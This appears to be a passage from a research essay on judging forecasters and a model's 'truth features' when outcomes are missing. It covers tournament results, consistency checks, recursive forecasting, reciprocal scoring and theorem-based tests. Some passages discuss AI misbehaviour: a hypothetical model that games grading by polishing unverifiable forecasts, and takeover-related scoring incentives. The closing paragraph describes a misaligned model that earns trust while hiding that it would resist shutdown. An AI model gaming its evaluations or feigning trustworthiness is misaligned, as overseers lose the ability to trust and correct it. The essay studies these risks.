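One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics put the chance of a yes at about 1%, and a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The two groups agreed about much else. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and the participants expected events before 2030 to have little effect on it.

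### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

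Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

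| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

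The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on these climate questions, so which group has the better track record depends on which questions are scored. Similarly, if a candidate feature leans towards expecting change, its score could depend heavily on which subjects supplied the outcomes.

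The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

### Reading the near-zero correlations

The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100. It did not measure their long-run accuracy, and nobody can for a long time yet.

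Short-run skill could carry over perfectly and still have zero correlation with forecasters' estimates. Suppose the true risk is 10%. Skilled forecasters answer 9% or 11%, and unskilled ones answer 1% or 19%, in equal numbers. Both groups average 10%, so skill has no correlation with the estimate, yet the skilled forecasters are nine times closer to the truth. Comparing the spread of estimates at each level of accuracy would help detect this, although forecasters can also agree because they share a mistake. If the correlation had been strong, with the accurate forecasters all giving low estimates, we would still have to assume that their skill carried over before we could conclude that the risk is low.

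The correlations show that the short-run record so far doesn't clearly indicate whether to raise or lower the risk estimates. One possible reason is that skill on short-run questions is irrelevant to long-run ones. Karger gave some reasons to think so in 2024, before the results were in. The resolvable questions were about specific indicators, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run. The long-run questions also depend on how regulators respond and how technology spreads through the economy over decades. Economists still dispute why countries grew in the past, even though they have the data.

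Another possibility is that 38 questions were too few to measure skill well. Suppose general forecasting skill correlates at 0.4 with the risk estimates, and scores on these questions correlate at 0.4 with general skill. If the remaining variation is unrelated, the scores correlate with the risk estimates at only about 0.16. A study of 169 people would miss a correlation that small nearly half the time. The participants' scores may have been even noisier, since the tournament required each of them to answer only some of the short-run questions.

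The questions may also have rewarded caution rather than skill. The institute attributes the success of the two simple rules partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and slow-moving quantities, which kept to their trends. A forecaster can score well on such questions through caution alone. But if caution had determined the whole score, we would expect the accurate forecasters to give low estimates of extinction risk too, and they didn't. Caution lowered scores on the AI questions, which may have cancelled out its advantage on the others.

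Alternatively, the participants may have been too similar in skill. That explains why experts and superforecasters couldn't be ranked by their record, but it is a less convincing explanation of the correlations, which compare individuals rather than groups. The public provides a wider range of skill. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts', even though the public sample had been far less accurate on short-run questions.

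That 2% deserves little weight, though. The same people's median estimate fell to one in 30 million when the researchers first showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events. Karger's team had not repeated this experiment with experts or superforecasters. If those groups' answers also depend strongly on how the question is asked, much of the variation in their risk estimates is unrelated to their beliefs about AI, and any correlation with accuracy would be harder to see.

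The best-supported explanation is that people who disagreed about AI's long-run risks mostly made similar short-run forecasts. Karger's team had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much. If people with opposite views about 2100 give the same forecasts for 2024, they earn the same scores whatever happens in 2024. This is the same tie between T and S, and it was visible before any question had resolved. More questions of the same kind would reduce the noise but wouldn't break the tie.

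The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the forecasts differ more on some of these. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The institute plans to compare accuracy at the 2024, 2030 and 2050 dates, which would test whether the same people remain more accurate.

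### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these became fully resolvable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

One set of questions asked which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The other, used only in 1997, asked whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a chance of predicting well, since both change slowly and have known warning signs. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

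Nuclear specialists did better than the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat the no-change rule by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, unlike the individuals in the later tournament. Their advantage did not come only from giving high probabilities more readily, because when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

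Border specialists had no such advantage over generalists. They scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. As the forecasting horizon lengthened, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear engineering rests on firmer principles than the study of secession.

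They also conclude that accuracy seems to decline more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. This encouraging result is the closest thing to direct evidence that a short-run record is useful at long range, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers compared specialists with generalists, and did not pick out the individuals with the best five-year scores and follow them. The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero.

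The horizons also overlap, because every forecast was cumulative. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so a participant who predicted this in 1997 got credit for it at 5, 10 and 25 years. India's tests came ten years after the 1988 forecasts, and North Korea's first test came nine years after the 1997 ones. North Korea was therefore the only new nuclear power to appear more than ten years after a forecast, and only for the 13 participants who made forecasts in 1988. The rest of the specialists' later record consists of countries that still had not tested a bomb. Predicting this correctly takes some skill, but it is weak evidence that the specialists can foresee distant change.

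Tetlock and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on what actually happened. Scoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons slightly increased the specialists' advantage, and scoring them as if there had been a nuclear war eliminated it. The specialists' actual Brier scores on nuclear war were better than the others', 0.01 against 0.06, because they had thought it less likely. If there had been a war between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. Forecasters who think rare disasters very unlikely score well as long as none happens.

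The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat over much longer periods:

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The specialists had the better record at 10 and 25 years, but preferring their forecast for 2097 hardly changes the answer, because the two groups' averages for that year differ by only two percentage points. Likewise, choosing between candidate features makes little difference to the answers when the features agree on the unresolvable questions.

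### From choosing a person to choosing a feature

We have more reason to expect skill to carry over in a person than in a feature. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises the traits and habits that correlated with short-run accuracy in Tetlock's best-known tournament. The best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge, thought more open-mindedly, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Most of these qualities should help with almost any question, including distant ones, but a direction in a model's activations has none of them. Its accuracy on measles counts comes from whatever it tracks, and whether it tracks the same thing on counterfactuals depends on how the model represents truth.

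Features are easier to test than people. A tournament participant answers a few dozen questions over several months, while a researcher can read a feature on thousands of questions in a day, without dropout, boredom or concern for reputation affecting the results. This removes much of the noise that makes the human results hard to interpret. Candidate features may also differ more sharply than tournament participants do. Experts and superforecasters were all trying to predict the same events and had read much of the same news, whereas one feature may track truth and another popular opinion, and researchers can use outcomes to tell the two apart.

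The human results also suggest combining candidates instead of choosing one, since the median forecast was much better than a typical individual's. Averaging works when people's errors partly cancel. It would help less with T and S, so picking the right one matters more. S errs in one direction, towards convention, and averaging the two would only halve that error. Candidate features from one model were also learned from the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes that independent people would not.

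Unlike a truth feature, people can explain their forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote more than five million words of explanation, and a reader can at least check whether a forecaster's argument about 2100 uses the same reasoning that succeeded in 2024. But those explanations changed few readers' minds, so a feature's lack of them may matter less than it seems.

Researchers could also test a feature's long-range accuracy without waiting years for the outcomes, which they can't do with a living forecaster. They could train a model only on text written before 1997, choose a feature using outcomes from the next two years, and score it on Tetlock's questions about 2022. A model limited to older text might be too weak for the test to be informative. The questions about borders would be the better test because several of the changes, such as those involving Russia and its neighbours,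 came more than ten years after the forecasts.

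## Substitutes for an outcome

A model trained only on old text could help with long-range questions whose answers are now known, but not with counterfactual or normative ones. To test a forecaster on those, researchers need something other than an outcome to check its answers against. They have proposed using the forecaster's other answers, its later forecasts, and the forecasts of other skilled people. A large supply of newly proved theorems is also now available.

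### Probabilities that contradict one another

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?". Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and we can see before the election that they don't. A trader could exploit the mistake by selling the forecaster two tickets, each of which pays $1 if its event happens. The forecaster would pay $1.20 for the pair and the trader would pay out only $1, making 20 cents whoever wins.

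The example comes from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, who built a test from ten such rules. Their main score is the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market whose opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities. If a statement has probability p and its negation has probability q, the score is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

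For 0.5 and 0.7, this is about 0.043. It is less than 20 cents because prices in this market move as the trader trades. Paleka and colleagues count any score of at least 0.01, roughly the score for 0.5 and 0.6, as a violation.

Another rule concerns conditional probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to a recession next year, 0.5 to the government losing the next election if there is a recession, and 0.45 to both happening. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30.

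Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using forecasters built on eight language models. The questions had all resolved, and they came from prediction sites or were generated from news articles. Forecasters with more consistency violations tended to have worse Brier scores, with an overall correlation of 0.62 on the prediction-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated less strongly with the Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38). But part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models have more of both.

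The rules also differed in how well they predicted accuracy. Violations of the conditional rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score on the two sets of questions. For negation the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Contrast-Consistent Search already enforces the negation rule. A search that also covered conditional statements might find better candidates, if the pattern among whole models also holds among features.

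Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit a consistency rule. The corrected forecasts broke that rule less often, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. A forecaster can even pass the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1, by answering 0.5 to everything. That forecaster would fail the conditional rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

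Like the stricter tests for a label-free search, these rules can't expose a coherent set of conventional opinions. Consider two claims about a world without Reagan: A, that the Soviet Union would have survived past 1991, and B, that the Cold War would have lasted past 2000. Two schools of thought might divide their probabilities like this:

| | First school | Second school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
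| A and B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| A but not B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B if A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The first school gives A a probability of 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6, as the conditional rule requires. The second gives A a probability of 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1. Although the schools disagree about almost everything, both also pass the other rules, because each derives all its answers from a single division of the possibilities.

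A feature that averaged the two schools would fail the conditional rule. It would give A a probability of 0.5 and the other claim, given A, a probability of 0.625. The product is about 0.31, but the feature would give both claims together a probability of 0.35. Consistency checks can therefore catch a feature that mixes the views of people who disagree, as long as they include this rule.

### Training on news that has resolved

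Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can compare long-range forecasters now. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used these checks on a model they had trained on outcomes.

Chandak and colleagues had language models draft nearly 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles. Filtering left 52,183, most of which ask for the name of a person or a place. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on these questions, rewarding it for correct answers and for well-judged probabilities. When they skipped the filtering, many questions revealed their answers, and training made the model a worse forecaster.

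They tested the result, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025 and came from news outlets they had not used in training. On a version of the Brier score adapted to open-ended answers, it beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It also gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, but fewer than several other large models. The same training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about 25 percentage points. In a smaller experiment using 20,000 questions, Qwen3-8B improved only from 19.3% to 22.4% on a separate set of questions.

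The training also improved the model's calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and science, which are unrelated to forecasting. This is evidence of transfer, although all the questions in those tests have known answers. Accuracy still fell gradually as the resolution dates grew more distant, from May to August.

For longer horizons, Chandak and colleagues had only consistency to go on. Their main text reports that it improved by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in their appendix give 15% and 4%. The detailed results also show which rules improved. Here they are beside the correlations that Paleka and colleagues found between each rule and forecasting error:

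| Rule | Correlation with error, prediction sites | Correlation with error, news | Change in violations after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.92 | 0.71 | −15% |
| Two conditions in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 | −3% |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 | −75% |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | +46% |
| Logical consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | −67% |

The two conditional rules, which best predict accuracy, improved much less than the rules for "and" and logical consequence. Violations of the negation rule became more severe. The results are therefore only weak evidence that training on this year's news made the model's forecasts for 2028 more accurate.

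Even a large improvement in consistency would have been weaker evidence than a gain in accuracy, because a consistency score compares a model's forecasts with each other rather than with what happened. A model that moved all its long-range answers towards one school of thought would become more consistent whether or not that school was right. The correlations also come from comparing different models, and the experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows that they needn't hold when someone changes a single model.

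Training on outcomes also never directly penalises a model for answering distant questions in a different way from near ones.

### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what this failure might look like. An imaginary model called Requiem makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Its three-month forecasts are longer and more polished, but they turn out to be wrong even where its short-range record suggests it could have got them right. During training, its developers could wait only about a month for an outcome, so they graded its longer forecasts on how good they looked, and the model learned to make them look good.

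The proposed remedy is to replace one long forecast with a chain of short ones. Take an election on 7 November, and suppose the model gives these probabilities that a certain candidate will win:

1. On 7 August it predicts what it will say in September, and answers 0.55.
2. On 7 September it predicts what it will say in October, and answers 0.60.
3. On 7 October it forecasts the election itself, and answers 0.70.

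The candidate wins. With squared errors, the penalty is (0.55 − 0.60)², or 0.0025, for the August forecast and 0.01 for the September forecast. The developers score only the October forecast against the actual result, and its penalty is 0.09.

This should encourage honest forecasts, as we can see by working backwards. In October, the model's best strategy is to give its real probability that the candidate will win. Its October forecast should therefore be honest, so in September its best prediction of that forecast is its real probability at the time. The same reasoning applies in August. Each forecast gets a score within about a month, and scores that came much later would not affect the choices of a model like Requiem.

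Unlike the election, which resolved on 7 November, the question of whether the Soviet Union would have survived without Reagan never resolves. A model that answers 0.9 on every date has a total penalty of zero, as does one that always answers 0.1. A model that moved from 0.55 to 0.60 to 0.70 as it read newly opened archives would have a penalty of 0.0125, which is worse than either. Arun calls the final comparison with reality "essential" because without it the model could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed.

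This would be a serious problem for anyone who used such a chain to choose among features, because the features that changed least between model versions would score best. Conventional opinion about old events changes slowly, so S might well beat T.

Long-range questions do resolve, but too late to help researchers check forecasts now. Yearly forecasts of pandemic deaths over the next century would form a chain of a hundred forecasts, and for most of that time a researcher could check only whether each one matched the next. A comment on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests similar chains for human forecasters, who have little incentive to work on a question about 2050. Such a chain might motivate forecasters who trust that someone will eventually score the last forecast, but it wouldn't show this year which of them was right.

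Errors can also build up along a chain. Suppose the model adds 0.05 to whatever it expects to say next. If its real probability is 0.60, it will say 0.65 in October, 0.70 in September and 0.75 in August. Arun expects training to correct this, because each forecast visibly differs from the next. But if no outcome ever arrives, the model can also remove the differences by answering 0.75 every time.

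Even checking a forecast against the eventual outcome can't show whether the forecast caused that outcome. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast correct. Forecasts about an AI takeover have a further problem, because the AI systems would control the final score if they took over. A model that optimized only for its score would therefore give whatever answer it expected them to reward.

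Arun reports no experiment, so we don't yet know whether real models would respond to these incentives as the argument predicts.

### Predicting other good forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's judgement. The organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster by how close their answer is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to match its answer is to do the same.

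The weakness of rewarding only agreement is that any shared answer earns the prize. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses money. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work, and expects careful people to reach the same answer.

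They tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. One group competed for prizes based on actual outcomes. A second group competed for prizes based on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The errors below are medians on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

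| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring was as good as real outcomes on the first measure, and slightly but significantly worse on the second. Applying the method to questions that never resolve is another case of transfer, which this experiment couldn't test because all its questions resolved within four weeks.

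A second experiment used counterfactual questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order (correlation 0.83). Both thought a combination of mask rules, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

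One part of the exercise did resolve. The forecasters' median estimate for deaths in 2020 under existing policies was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring can't catch such errors, because people who make the same mistake still match one another. Their agreement about policies may hide similar errors. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found relatively weak evidence for such orders, though these studies often looked at less strict versions.

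The method can also discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others understand does better by ignoring it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. In a survey after the experiment, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

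In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, but acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. The newsletter article *the forecasting proficiency test* suggests a related use, identifying good forecasters before their questions resolve. It estimates that a reliable record otherwise takes about 100 resolved questions.

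Reciprocal scoring would lose much of its benefit if we used it on features. It improves human forecasts by giving people a reason to work harder, and incentives have no effect on a direction in a model's activations. The method would then only measure agreement. A researcher could score each candidate on how well it matches truth features from other models, but those models learned from much of the same text, so their features would reflect the same conventional opinions. On a question where the conventional opinion is wrong, only S would match them.

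### Theorems proved after the choice

Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, because a proof can show that nearly everyone was wrong. Until recently, new proofs of open conjectures arrived too slowly to make a useful test set. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems, found by an unreleased model for roughly $2,000 in computation. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. In November Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

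Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts, or some 325, come with code in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof. The code makes the labels more trustworthy. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release, after finding a sign error in one that also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code.

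AI agents have also found bugs in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which includes four additional kernels that can recheck any proof. One of them has a formal proof of its consistency, and mathematicians used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel confirms only that the code proves a formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement matches the conjecture in words. Xena recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, and noted in November that nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's release. Anyone who used the theorems as labels would want to run those tests first.

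Researchers could use these theorems to test a feature that they had already chosen by outcomes. The following procedure is a suggestion, not a published experiment:

1. Take an open-weight model whose training data ends before the proofs appeared. Run a label-free search, and choose a candidate by its Brier score on resolved forecasts.
2. Collect conjectures that machine-checked proofs have since settled. Word each one as mathematicians did before the proof, and add its negation so that the set contains as many false statements as true ones.
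3. Use older text to record which answer mathematicians expected.
4. Measure the AUROC of every candidate, including the rejected ones, and do so separately for the conjectures that turned out as expected and those that didn't.

The last two steps are necessary because mathematicians usually expect a famous conjecture to be true, and they are often right. Most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a feature that tracks expert opinion would get it right as easily as one that tracks truth. Suppose the test has 200 conjectures and experts expected the correct answer on 180. S would be right on those 180 and wrong on the 20 surprises. Its score of 90% might beat T's if the model were too weak to work out many of the answers.

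Twenty is a small sample, and results on the surprises may be hard to interpret. If every candidate scored about 0.5 on them, the model might not know the answers, since an open-weight model is probably weaker than the one that found the proofs. The clearest negative result would be a chosen candidate failing on the surprises while a rejected one did well. That would show that selecting on outcomes had led to the wrong feature for a subject where right answers certainly exist.

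These theorems are also a filtered sample, like the resolved forecasts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers fewer than a tenth of them. Problems that an AI could solve are probably also easier for other models to judge. The supply of proved theorems will grow, though. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become very good at proving theorems. They also discuss calls to translate all of mathematics into formal code, and warn that doing so hastily could cause lasting damage.

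A good result would be encouraging, because proving theorems is very different from predicting interest rates, but it might not extend to philosophy. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and largely on which axioms to start from, while philosophers who disagree about free will often dispute each other's premises. A proof assistant could confirm that a conclusion about free will follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true.

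Developers can also check mathematical answers during training, and they already reward models for getting them right. In this respect, which matters most for S, mathematics is more like measles counts than like free will. A feature could pass the theorem test, even on surprising results, if it tracked truth only where training could check it and followed conventional opinion elsewhere, including on philosophical questions.

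Questions about an AI's own safety add the possibility of deception. A misaligned model that wanted people's trust would have as much reason to be right about theorems as about forecasts. A feature that tracked what the model wanted people to believe could therefore do well on both, and first fail on the question of whether the model would resist being shut down.
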